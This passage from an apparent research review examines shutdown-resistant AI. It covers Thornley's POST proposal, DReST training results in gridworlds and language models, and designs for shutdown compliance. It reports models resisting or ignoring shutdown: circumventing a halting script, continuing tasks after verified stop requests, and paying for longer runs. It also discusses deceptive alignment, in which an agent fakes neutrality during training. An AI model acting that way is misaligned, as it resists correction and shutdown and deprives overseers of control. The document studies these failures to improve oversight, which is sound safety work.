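A verdict of "met by construction" applies only to an agent that already has the right preferences, so it is of little use unless developers can build one. Thornley and his collaborators have tried to train such agents, starting with very simple ones in small grids and moving on to neural networks and language models. Their training reliably makes agents choose at random between run lengths. It has been much less successful at making language models refuse to give anything up for a longer run, which is the behaviour that matters for shutdown.

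### A reward that falls with repetition

The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same environment many times. Each run is a *mini-episode*, and the series is a *meta-episode*. The agent remembers nothing from one run to the next and every run looks the same, so it cannot tell which run it is in. In each run, it earns a preliminary reward for the task from whatever reward function developers would otherwise have used. The training program then multiplies this reward by a factor that shrinks as the agent repeats the same trajectory length.

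Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use agents that collect coins. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where:

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1;
- N is the number of earlier runs in the series in which the agent chose the same length;
- k is the number of lengths available;
- m is the highest total coin value the agent could have collected at the length it chose.

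Dividing by m makes the best result at each length count equally, so the agent does not earn more from a long run just because more coins are in reach. The term (i − 1)/k is how many times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had chosen evenly. Choosing an overused length therefore reduces the reward, and choosing an underused one increases it.

For example, suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always gets the best result available at the length it picks. The agent earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if it repeats the length, and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, if it switches. An agent that always picks the same length therefore earns 1.95 over the two runs. Switching would earn 2.05, but the agent cannot plan to switch because it does not know which run it is in. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin each time, which earns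 2.00 on average, compared with 1.97 for a coin weighted 90:10.

The gap widens as the series gets longer. Over 64 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns a total reward of about 19, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns about 67. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected reward must choose each length with equal probability and do as well as possible at each. Such a policy satisfies POST under the behavioural definition of preference.

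This theorem concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. DReST also rules out standard value-based methods, which estimate how good each action is and take the best, because they cannot learn to choose at random. It needs a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. This is a mild restriction, since developers commonly train language models that way.

### Measuring randomness and performance

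Thornley and colleagues score each agent on two measures, one for each half of POST. The *neutrality score* is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length:

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), summing over every length l,

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. A 90:10 split scores about 0.47. The score is easy to confuse with Neutrality, the condition that an agent never pays to change the odds of different shutdown times. It measures only how randomly the agent picks a length when it can choose one outright.

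The *usefulness score* compares the agent's performance with the best possible performance at the length it chose:

Σ P(l) × E[C | l] / max E[C | l],

where C is the value of the coins collected and the maximum is over all policies.

In the main gridworld, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a shutdown-delay button, which adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one. An agent that presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin scores 1 on both usefulness and neutrality. If it took a coin worth 1 on its short runs, its usefulness would be 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75. An agent that always presses the button and takes the coin worth 3 scores 1 on usefulness and 0 on neutrality. It also averages 3 per run, while the agent that presses the button half the time averages 2.5. The usefulness score doesn't count this difference,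 and Thorstad bases an objection on it.

### Results in a single grid

Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents whose reward was the value of the coins. All of them used a tabular form of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. "Tabular" means the agent stores separate probabilities for each situation instead of using a neural network. Each agent played 131,072 runs. For the DReST agents, these runs were grouped into 2,048 series of 64.

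The default agents learned to press the delay button nearly every time and had an average neutrality score of 0.20. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99. Their usefulness was slightly lower, at 0.90 against 0.94 for the default agents. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents, even though they also had to learn about lengths, because they learned about both from each run.

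Developers may have to guess m, because they may not know the best result available at each length. Thornley and colleagues tested this by leaving m out in a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin whose value they varied. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. That is a fairly loose standard, since an agent that picks one length about 89% of the time scores 0.5. Thornley and colleagues argue that this is random enough, because an agent that leaves its length to a biased coin would still be foolish to give anything up to bias it further. Lowering λ would also make the method tolerate larger errors in m.

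These experiments show that the reward works as designed, but they cannot test whether the behaviour generalises, because a tabular agent learns nothing it can use on a grid it was not trained on.

### Neural networks in new grids

A team that included Thornley, with Carissa Cullen as first author, took up generalisation in *Towards shutdownable agents*. The team trained neural networks on many gridworlds and tested them on others, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, with DReST series of 32 runs. The scores on the unseen grids, averaged over five training runs, were:

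| Agent | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The DReST agents also chose randomly between lengths on new grids, though less evenly than in the tabular experiment. They were more useful than default agents on these grids, which surprised the team, while default agents did better on the training grids. The team suggests that random choice keeps agents from fitting the training grids too closely, as other kinds of randomness in training do.

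Another possible explanation is that usefulness weights each length by how often the agent chooses it. A default agent settles on one length in each grid, perhaps usually the long one, while a DReST agent also gets credit for short runs, where the best route may be easier to find. A score of 0.74 still means that the agents missed about a quarter of the value available to them.

The DReST agents overtook the default agents on unseen grids within 10 million steps, even though they played each grid 32 times and so saw fewer different grids in the same number of steps. Developers could instead reward agents directly for their neutrality and usefulness scores, but calculating these exactly requires tracing how the agent's policy plays out through the whole environment, which is impractical outside small grids. DReST requires only a count of the lengths chosen and a rough value for m.

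### Language models, and a correction

The first results for language models were better than the current ones. A version of *Towards shutdownable agents* from earlier in 2026 reported that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B chose between lengths almost perfectly evenly after training. The earlier finding that training roughly halved the average probability of paying for a longer run also comes from that version. In October 2026, the team announced that the order of the options had partly caused some of its language-model results. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first can appear to choose at random. The team reran the experiments with four other models, three of them larger than the first two. This time it shuffled the options and had the models reason briefly before answering.

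The new training set has 2,048 prompts. A typical prompt is a request for a data analysis that gives the model four options. It can stop after 50,000 timesteps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3 out of 10, or after 100,000 timesteps with one scoring 9 or 7. The model should choose at random between the 5 and the 9 and avoid the other two. For each prompt, the team sampled 32 answers in parallel and applied the DReST reward to them as a series. The team also trained default models on the same prompts with a reward proportional to the score alone.

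The team then ran two main tests, each with 500 prompts. The first used prompts of the same kind about six types of task that did not appear in training. The second used prompts that offered lotteries, to see whether a model trained to satisfy POST would also satisfy Neutrality. In one lottery prompt, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a later one, with work scoring 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its work would then score 1 if shutdown is early and 7 if it is later. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent declines it because it lowers the score at each length by 2.

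DReST made the most difference where paying raised the expected score only slightly, so the team added 300 prompts in which paying raised it by 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Neutrality score, default → DReST | Pays for a longer run, default → DReST | Pays when the gain is low, default → DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
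| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The neutrality scores understate how neutral the models are, because the team estimated each score from only eight answers per prompt. With so few answers, even a fair coin would average about 0.90. To check for order effects, the team recalculated the scores from answers given with the options in a fixed order, and nearly all of the randomness remained. All four DReST models had usefulness scores of at least 0.99. DReST training used the same prompts and settings as default training. The method suits language models because many training algorithms already sample several answers to each prompt.

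The results on paying are weaker. All four models paid less often after DReST training than after default training, but they paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. The team takes the drop as support for Thornley's prediction that training agents to satisfy POST also makes them more neutral. The direction of the change does support the prediction, but the theorem concludes that an agent satisfying POST and the other premises never pays, and these models usually do. Either their random choices do not amount to POST outside prompts like those in training, or the models violate another premise. An obvious candidate is ILPACS, the premise about not paying to shift the odds.

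The low-gain test supports the same conclusion. How much a longer run would raise the expected score should make no difference to a neutral agent. The DReST-trained Qwen model paid 68% of the time on the main test and 45% when the gain was low, which suggests that it was still weighing the expected score. These models are small by current standards and were trained only on prompts with fixed shutdown times. More competent models might connect the two kinds of choice, as Thornley expects, or they might be better at working out that paying raises the expected score.

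### Whether the training only adds noise

A model that became more random in every choice would also pay less often, because its rate would drift from 90% towards 50%. The team has several reasons to think that added randomness is not the whole explanation. In the low-gain test, training took Qwen and Granite below 50%, where drift alone could not take them. Raising the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature makes its answers more random, but this changed how often it paid by at most about two percentage points before many answers became unreadable. No temperature made it as random as DReST training did, though, so the comparison is incomplete.

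The team also wrote control prompts with a clear right answer. When a change to the shutdown odds improved the work at one length without harming it at the other, the DReST models made the change 95% to 100% of the time. When a change lowered both the expected score and the score at each length, they made it only 3% to 8% of the time. Default models made the change 99% to 100% of the time in the first case and 2% to 6% in the second.

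DReST training adds a little noise, but not enough to explain why the models less often make sacrifices to change when shutdown happens. The noise is most visible in gpt-oss-20b, whose default version moved shutdown earlier 99% of the time when doing so would improve its work, compared with 92% for the DReST version. The evidence that noise doesn't explain the change is also less direct for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma, because neither fell below 50% on either test.

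### Requirements the experiments reach

None of these experiments tests whether an agent complies with a shutdown command. In the gridworld, the agent can press a button to delay shutdown, and the run ends automatically when time runs out. The language models only answer questions about a future shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) does send shutdown requests to working agents, but none of its seven models had DReST training.

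The tests on paying for a longer run are the most relevant to the requirement that an agent not prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. They are easy versions of the problem, since each prompt describes the action, its cost and the resulting odds. An agent in deployment would have to notice that it could affect shutdown, and its options might include deceiving someone. The first version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports an early experiment that came closer to these conditions, in which a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, could get a longer run by influencing a human overseer. Default models did so 91% of the time and DReST models 47%. That is a large drop, but a model choosing at random between the two options would also do so about 50% of the time.

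The evidence on the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed comes from a control in which the model could pay to make early shutdown more likely. The DReST models did this in at most 2.4% of their answers. Default models hardly ever did it either, so the result does not show that DReST prevents the behaviour, only that the training did not teach the models to seek early shutdown, as a plain penalty on long runs might have done.

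The experiments offer only limited evidence that the agents pursue goals competently. Language models get usefulness scores near 1 by choosing "the stronger analysis" over "the weaker analysis", without having to produce either. The team plans to test agents on harder tasks, including operating a computer. The experiments don't test the two remaining requirements, because none includes a shutdown button that can break or a chance for the agent to build another agent.

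All the evidence on DReST described here comes from Thornley and his co-authors, so independent replication would be valuable. Their own correction shows how much the results can depend on the form of the prompts.

### Whether POST is easier to train than the alternatives

POST is meant as a second line of defence. If developers could reliably train an agent to want what people want, it would shut down when they wanted it to, and preference gaps would be unnecessary. Developers could also train the agent to be averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley thinks both traits are hard to instil, and the proposal makes sense only if POST is easier to instil.

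Thornley and colleagues base their argument on two well-known ways training goes wrong. In *reward misspecification*, developers reward the wrong behaviour, often because they cannot tell good behaviour from bad. To train an aversion to resistance, they would have to recognise every form of resistance, including subtle manipulation, and each case they missed would teach the agent that resistance is rewarded. Training POST only requires them to observe how long each run lasted. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the rewards are right but the agent learns a goal that matches them only in training. Thornley and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem for POST because the rule is simple.

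The experiments support much of the first point. The reward is a short formula, it works with rough estimates of m, and it produced random choice in every kind of agent the researchers tried. But the correction shows that developers can't always tell why an agent chose a particular length from the choice alone. They also need to vary irrelevant features, such as the order of the options, to tell whether the agent is choosing at random or following a cue.

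The evidence on the second point is mixed. Random choice carried over well to new grids and new kinds of task, but the effect on Neutrality, the property that keeps an agent from resisting shutdown, was modest. If developers have to close the gap by penalising attempts to change the shutdown odds that sacrifice performance at every possible run length, they lose part of the advantage. Run length is easy to observe, but identifying such a sacrifice requires knowing what would have happened at the lengths that did not occur.

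The claim is also comparative, but nobody has yet compared DReST with training directly against resisting shutdown. The experiments compared DReST with untrained models and models trained for a high score, neither of which had any training against resistance. A fair test would train one group of models with DReST and another directly against resistance, with the same effort, and then measure both in situations unlike their training. The Cullen team lists a similar test as future work. Researchers could also check whether the effect survives later training on ordinary tasks. Default training on the team's prompts raised the rate of paying for a longer run from 80.5% to 87.0% in Qwen and from 81.4% to 86.1% in Granite, so ordinary rewards may gradually undo some of DReST's effect.

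In his 2024 forum post, Thornley also claimed that this kind of training largely avoids *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well during training to protect goals it will pursue later. The experiments provide almost no evidence on this claim. An agent that recognised it was being trained could get the same neutrality score as a neutral agent by choosing run lengths at random during training, then favour long runs afterwards.

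## Shutting down when the button is pressed

The first requirement is that the agent shuts down once someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues rely on the agent's utility function to meet this requirement, whereas in Thornley's design the button itself shuts the agent down, so preference gaps matter only before the press. If the agent has to shut itself down, POST gives it no reason to do so and can leave it with a reason to keep running.

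### Halting the agent or asking it to stop

In Soares and colleagues' model, a press changes only what the agent observes. The agent then picks a final action, and only some of the available actions count as shutting down. It picks one of those because Uₛ assigns c to shutting down and a lower amount to anything else. Any gap between the two amounts is enough. (The level of c, not the gap, creates the incentives to prevent or cause a press.) Soares and colleagues also assume that the programmers can specify which actions amount to a safe shutdown, which they admit is unrealistic.

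In Thornley's 2024 paper, the agent does not choose whether to shut down once the button is pressed. Pressing the button transmits a signal that causes the agent to shut down, and the decision tree ends there. Thornley assumes that the agent always responds to the button, and asks how to design one that leaves the button working and under human control. Compliance is therefore the first part of his problem statement, but his theorems concern only what the agent does before a press.

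In the causal model used in *Human Control* (2023), the agent first makes a decision that can influence the human. The human responds, and the agent then decides, in light of that response, whether to obey. This second decision affects whether the system and any subagents actually shut down. Thornley's set-up omits the second decision and goes straight from the human's response to the shutdown.

On a Unix system, an operator can send a program a terminate signal, which the program may catch and ignore, or a kill signal, which the operating system enforces. A shutdown button that works like a kill signal meets the requirement whatever the agent wants, provided the mechanism can halt the agent without its help. But a sudden halt can be dangerous if the agent is flying an aircraft or halfway through changing a database. Developers may therefore want a button that asks the agent to wind down,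 in which case the agent's preferences also matter after the press.

### Where a trajectory ends

Thornley has defined trajectory-length in more than one way. In his 2024 forum post, he counts the time until someone presses the button. The main definition in the 2025 paper counts the timesteps until the agent is shut down. Later in that paper, he suggests that "shutdown" could mean receiving a signal that tells the agent to shut itself down. These definitions agree if the signal halts the agent at once, but they differ if the agent can receive the signal and keep operating.

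Suppose a paperclip-making agent has made nine paperclips in two timesteps when the shutdown signal arrives. Its total will stay at nine if it stops, or reach 17 if it works for two more timesteps.

If length is measured only up to the signal, both trajectories have length 2. POST allows the agent any preferences between trajectories of the same length, and this agent prefers more paperclips, so it always carries on. If the trajectory itself also ends at the signal, the later paperclips are not part of it and the agent does not care about them. Stopping and carrying on then yield the same trajectory, so the agent has no preference between them and will sometimes carry on.

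Thornley had a good reason to measure an outcome's length up to the signal. He wanted a neutral robot to avoid being hit by cars. Suppose a trash-collecting robot is certain that the signal will come at timestep 5. Crossing a busy road gives it an equal chance of totalling 4 or 0, while waiting for a gap gives it 3 for certain. A crash is not a signal, so every outcome has the same length, and the robot compares an average of 2 with 3 and waits. However, cutting the power to a disobedient agent is not a signal either, so on this definition the agent has the same sort of reason to protect its power supply as to stay out of traffic.

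If length is instead measured up to the moment the agent actually halts, the paperclip agent's life has length 2 if it stops and length 4 if it carries on. An agent that is certain of these outcomes has no preference between them, so it sometimes obeys and sometimes doesn't, and POST doesn't determine how often.

A competent agent would not be certain, since an attempt to halt might fail and its operators might cut the power if it ignored them. Neutrality then applies. Suppose the agent makes four paperclips in each further timestep, and trying to halt costs it a tenth of a paperclip if the attempt fails:

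| Response to the signal | Total if it halts at once | Total if it halts one timestep later |
|---|---|---|
| Try to halt; stay idle if that fails | 9 | 9 |
| Try to halt; keep working if that fails | 9 | 12.9 |
| Ignore the signal | 9 | 13 |

A neutral agent ignores the signal, because doing so is at least as good as either alternative at each length and better at the longer one. The usual argument for ReSIC does not apply here, because it relies on resistance using up resources that the agent could have put towards its goals. An agent that ignores a request keeps pursuing those goals, and in this example it would have to give something up to obey.

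The agent loses little by trying to halt, though, so a weak trained motive could be enough to make it try. If developers give it an aversion worth half a paperclip to ignoring the signal, ignoring the signal scores 8.5 and 12.5, which is worse at both lengths than trying to halt and continuing to work if that fails. The agent therefore always tries to halt, even though it expects the attempt to succeed, because it gives no weight to how likely each length is. If length is instead measured up to the signal, the aversion has to outweigh all the work the agent could still do after the press.

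Measuring the robot's running time up to the moment it halts therefore makes training easier. Developers could keep the robot cautious in traffic by counting a halt as a shutdown only if it follows a signal. A crash would then not count as a shutdown, and ignoring the signal would still lengthen the robot's running time.

| What a press does | How length is counted | Behaviour after the press | Verdict on compliance |
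|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the agent | Either way | No choice remains | Met on the condition that the mechanism works |
| Asks the agent to halt | To the signal | Carries on if that serves its goals | Not supplied; training must outweigh all further work |
| Asks the agent to halt | To the actual halt | Random if outcomes are certain; otherwise the cheaper response | Not supplied; a weak trained motive can be enough |

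Utility indifference does better than POST with a button that only asks, because it rewards the agent for shutting down.

### Obedience by strict priority

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) present another design with incomplete preferences, which directly addresses what an agent does after a shutdown instruction. They use an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but has to learn them from the human's choices, and add an instruction to shut down or stay on. The robot either decides whether to shut down and what to do about its task, or defers both decisions to the human.

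Benavoli and colleagues want the robot always to obey an instruction to shut down or stay on. They also want its preferences about the task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown. Independence implies that the value of an option is the sum of two numbers, one for the shutdown choice and one for the task. The first number has to depend on the instruction, since otherwise the robot would favour the same choice whatever the human said. It is higher when the robot does as it is told.

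The size of this bonus is hard to set. Suppose it is 10, and each task is worth 4. The robot obeys if disobeying would let it finish two more tasks (worth 8), but disobeys if it could finish three more (worth 12). No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options infinitely good, so the robot could not choose between better and worse ways of doing its task.

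Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a *lexicographic* utility. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of task value can make up for disobedience.

Obedience in this design comes from strict priority, not from a preference gap. The incomplete preferences are the human's. A person forced to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days. This makes them look unreliable, and a robot that is sure of its own estimates then stops deferring to them. Letting people say that they cannot compare two options avoids the problem.

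The design meets the compliance requirement by construction, but only for a robot that has these priorities. Benavoli and colleagues think the priorities would be hard to learn from examples of human choices. If the examples leave out the instruction, the robot learns to favour whichever option the human chose more often, shutting down or staying on. They therefore suggest building in the priority and having the robot learn only the value of tasks. That is simple in a formal model, but developers do not know how to write a strict priority into a neural network. Training one in raises the same worries about reliability that led Thornley to propose POST. The game also fixes the instruction before the robot moves, so it does not test whether the robot would try to prevent the instruction.

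Developers could try to combine the two designs, since POST places almost no limits on preferences between same-length trajectories. Giving strict priority to obeying the shutdown signal would violate Continuity, which the proof of Neutrality+ assumes among trajectories of the same length. It would also lead the agent to give up any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in its chance of obeying. A modest, finite aversion to ignoring the signal fits the proof better, and it may be enough if a trajectory's length is measured up to the point where the agent halts.

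### How current language models respond

The following experiments used models that had not been trained to satisfy POST, so the results show how far ordinary training secures compliance and are not evidence about POST-agents.

In the maths-problem experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), models resisted shutdown by getting round a script that would have halted them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether models tamper with a shutdown mechanism than about whether they obey a request to shut down.

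Clearer instructions worked much less well on Grok 4 than on o3 and GPT-5. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Benavoli and colleagues also note that most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers write and which should take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for their suggestion that models should give system prompts strict priority.

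The DeepMind team removed the resistance by explaining how to let the shutdown happen, and got the same result by telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If a wish to survive had caused the resistance, this second explanation should have made it worse. Thorstad adds that the study covered a single harmless task and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer a survival motive, but they are less reassuring about whether models will obey, since an operator in an emergency may not word a request so carefully.

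Biyani and colleagues study how models respond to requests to stop. Their method, ShutdownMod, cuts off a recording of an agent at work at a sampled point and inserts such a request. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask to have the request's digital signature checked. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

The team tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line jobs; and SWE-chat, which contains developers' recorded sessions with coding agents. Six kinds of request at ten points in each recording gave 63,000 tests. In smaller, earlier runs on the first two collections, the models had no way to check who had sent the request. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply, with the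 signature check and without it:

| Model | SWE-bench, with / without | Terminal-Bench, with / without | SWE-chat, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 / 8.7 | 11.7 / 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 / 16.0 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 / 11.0 | 3.9 / 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 / 6.7 | 1.1 / 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 3.7 | 0 |
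| Fable 5 | 0.1 / 3.7 | 0.0 / 23.0 | 0 |

With the signature check, most models nearly always stop, but many don't without it, and they often continue the task without mentioning the request. Some suspicion is reasonable, because anyone can write "stop" in a file. When the team hid a shutdown request in data that the models read during a task, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen never did. If the button works by sending the agent a request, the agent therefore needs a way to tell its operators from everyone else.

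Doubts about the sender do not explain every failure, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed the request. The stated reasons varied between collections. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. On SWE-chat, 26% put the task first, and a further 19% agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which may be a mistake about the interface rather than resistance. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason, and 14% said that the work was nearly finished. In one case, Kimi received a token-budget warning with an instruction to stop immediately and treated it as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. These stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

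The tests are limited measures of compliance. The benchmark tests block the model's commands, and a model choosing to stop in its reply does not show that a running system would stay off. The models also had only the goals in their instructions, whereas the shutdown problem is most serious for agents that have picked up unwanted goals in training.

Even so, the low rates suggest that ordinary training can give a model much of the motive to obey that POST doesn't provide. DReST training might weaken that motive, because a model that has learned to choose at random between run lengths could treat a request to stop as another random choice and obey only some of the time. Researchers could check this by running ShutdownMod on the DReST and default versions of the same model.

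## Not preventing the button from being pressed

Thornley designed POST mainly to stop agents from preventing shutdown. An agent that satisfies Neutrality never gives anything up to change when shutdown comes, and nearly every way of blocking a shutdown button uses up something the agent could have used to pursue its goals. The design therefore meets this requirement as long as, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that is no worse for any trajectory length and better for at least one. This condition usually holds, but it fails in some realistic cases, several of which involve deceiving people.

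The argument applies only to agents that have learned Neutrality. The language models in *Towards shutdownable agents* had not fully learned it. DReST training made them pay for a longer run less often, but they still did so sometimes.

### Why a neutral agent allows shutdown

In the paperclip example, Thornley's agent can give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, which cuts the chance of early shutdown from 90% to 10%. An agent that maximises its expected total resists, because resisting raises that total from 1.2 paperclips to 1.8. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it one paperclip short whether shutdown comes early (0 instead of 1) or late (2 instead of 3).

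The two kinds of agent differ more as the stakes rise. If a surviving agent could make 1,002 paperclips in the second timestep instead of two, the expected totals would be 101.2 for allowing shutdown and 901.8 for resisting. The maximiser would then resist even if it lost hundreds of paperclips by doing so. The neutral agent would still lose one paperclip at each length by resisting, so it would allow shutdown. This is an attraction of Neutrality, because more capable agents generally have more to gain from staying on.

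The general result needs two further premises. *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* (ReSIC) concerns the agent's situation, meaning the set of options open to it. It holds if, for every available way of resisting, R, there is an available way of allowing shutdown, A, such that:

1. A and R give positive probability to the same trajectory lengths;
2. the agent prefers A to R given at least one of those lengths;
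3. the agent weakly prefers A to R given each of them.

*Maximality* covers choices among more than two options. An agent that satisfies it never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the options that remain.

If ReSIC holds, then for any available way of resisting shutdown, R, there is an available way of allowing it, A, that meets the three conditions above. Neutrality applies under these conditions, so the agent prefers A to R. By Maximality, it never chooses R while A is available, whatever its other options are. Since R could be any way of resisting, the agent never resists shutdown when ReSIC holds.

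The agent need not choose A. Suppose the paperclip agent could also try a new machine, which does nothing to the button and yields half a paperclip over a short life and four over a long one. Neutrality does not rank this option against Allow, so an agent satisfying only Neutrality and Maximality would pick between them at random. A neutral+ agent would try the machine, because it scores 4.5 against 4. Neither agent would resist, because Allow is better than Resist at both lengths, which is enough to eliminate Resist.

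Thornley thinks ReSIC holds in almost all situations, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could nearly always have spent on what it values. His 2024 forum post had proposed a stronger hypothesis, that resisting has this drawback in every situation. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but developers would still have to find out which situations are the exceptions.

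ReSIC also fails if the agent values resistance for its own sake. If defeating an attempt to stop it were worth 1.5 paperclips to the agent, resisting would yield the equivalent of 1.5 paperclips over a short life and 3.5 over a long one. Allowing shutdown would yield 1 and 3, so Neutrality would require the agent to resist. Thornley thinks this is the only kind of preference between same-length trajectories that developers have to avoid. Most agents seem unlikely to have it, but agents trained to keep intruders out of computer systems might come to value keeping control in general, so developers should test them for it.

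### Whether the agent resists at random

DReST training teaches an agent to choose at random between trajectory lengths, which raises the concern that it would also resist shutdown at random. That would be a serious failure, because an agent that resisted half the time would have a 99.9% chance of resisting at least once in ten shutdown attempts.

Thornley replies that a competent agent assigns some probability to every trajectory length, whichever action it takes. Allowing and resisting shutdown are therefore same-length lotteries, so Neutrality applies to them.

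An agent certain that blocking the button would prevent an early shutdown would sometimes resist. If it thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance of an early shutdown despite the blocked button, it would always allow shutdown, provided resisting had some downside for it. But a neural network might not treat a one-in-a-million chance differently from no chance at all.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a related problem in a comment on Thornley's forum post. To apply the 2024 version of Neutrality, an agent has to consider what would happen if people left it running after it had behaved egregiously. If such cases are unlikely enough, they will never appear in training, so it is hard to see how the agent would learn to care about them in the right way. Thornley answered that other agents, such as expected-utility maximisers, also have to consider very unlikely outcomes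 if they follow their principles strictly. In practice, either kind of agent could rely on rules of thumb, and a neutral agent's rule might be never to sacrifice anything to change the odds of shutdown.

That rule would deal with ordinary resistance, but the comparison with expected-utility maximisers is too favourable to neutral+ agents. When a maximiser misjudges a one-in-a-million outcome, it weights the error by only one in a million. A neutral+ agent gives each trajectory length a weight that does not depend on how likely that length is given its action, so if it misjudges how well things would go in the rare case where it survives, the error can determine what it does.

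### Resistance as a by-product

An agent can prevent the button from being pressed as a side effect of doing something else. In Thornley's Paperclip Factory case, a neutral agent builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place to make paperclips. (The 2024 post uses a lemonade stand instead.) If building there counts as resisting shutdown, ReSIC is false, because the agent has no better use for its resources.

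Suppose the factory would make 5 paperclips over a short life and 12 over a long one if built on the button, but 4.9 and 11.8 if built at the next-best site. Neutrality requires the agent to build on the button, because that site is better at each length. The agent would make the same choice if building there made a press more likely. It isn't trying to stay on, and it would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else.

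Thornley proposes giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that its work is extremely unlikely to block them all by accident. If the work had an independent one-in-ten chance of blocking each of three routes, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking all three. This is sound engineering practice, and it works much better with a neutral agent than with one that tries to find and block every route.

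The weak point is that the routes for shutting down an agent may not be independent. Useful agents often need to be reliable, and measures that protect a service from accidents can weaken several of these routes at once. An agent that runs a payments system might keep copies of itself on servers in several countries so that no single fault interrupts payments. That would make it harder to stop the agent by ending one process, cutting power to one building or disconnecting one network. Adding more routes of the same kind would not help much. Operators need at least one route that ordinary reliability work does not affect, such as a stop signal that reaches every copy, and they need to test it again as the agent's work expands.

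An agent may also be able to resist shutdown without giving anything up. For example, an agent waiting for a delivery of steel may have computing time that it can't use to make paperclips, so it could use that time to block the button. If blocking and not blocking the button give equally good results at each length, the agent has no preference and may do either. Thornley suggests that people can probably arrange for resistance always to leave the agent at least slightly worse off. One way would be to let the agent save unused computing time for later. The saved time would be useless if shutdown came at once, but ReSIC requires a loss at only one length.

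### Survival as a sign of strength

A more awkward exception arises when the agent would learn something about itself by surviving. Thornley credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting such situations. His version, Evidence of Power, matches the first example, except that if the agent resists and survives, it expects to make ten paperclips in the second timestep instead of two. The agent expects more because it would take its survival as evidence that it was powerful, and a powerful agent can make more paperclips.

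Resisting is now worse if shutdown comes early (0 paperclips against 1) but better if it comes late (10 against 3). Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, so an agent that satisfied only Neutrality and Maximality might resist. Under Neutrality+, if a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, the agent always resists, because resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4.

Different exchange rates between the lengths can reverse this. If developers trained the agent to act as though early shutdown had a fixed 90% chance, allowing would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and resisting would score 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so the agent would allow shutdown. The same holds for any fixed chance above 87.5%. But an agent trained with such a high figure would give little weight to long-term projects, so developers would probably choose a lower one.

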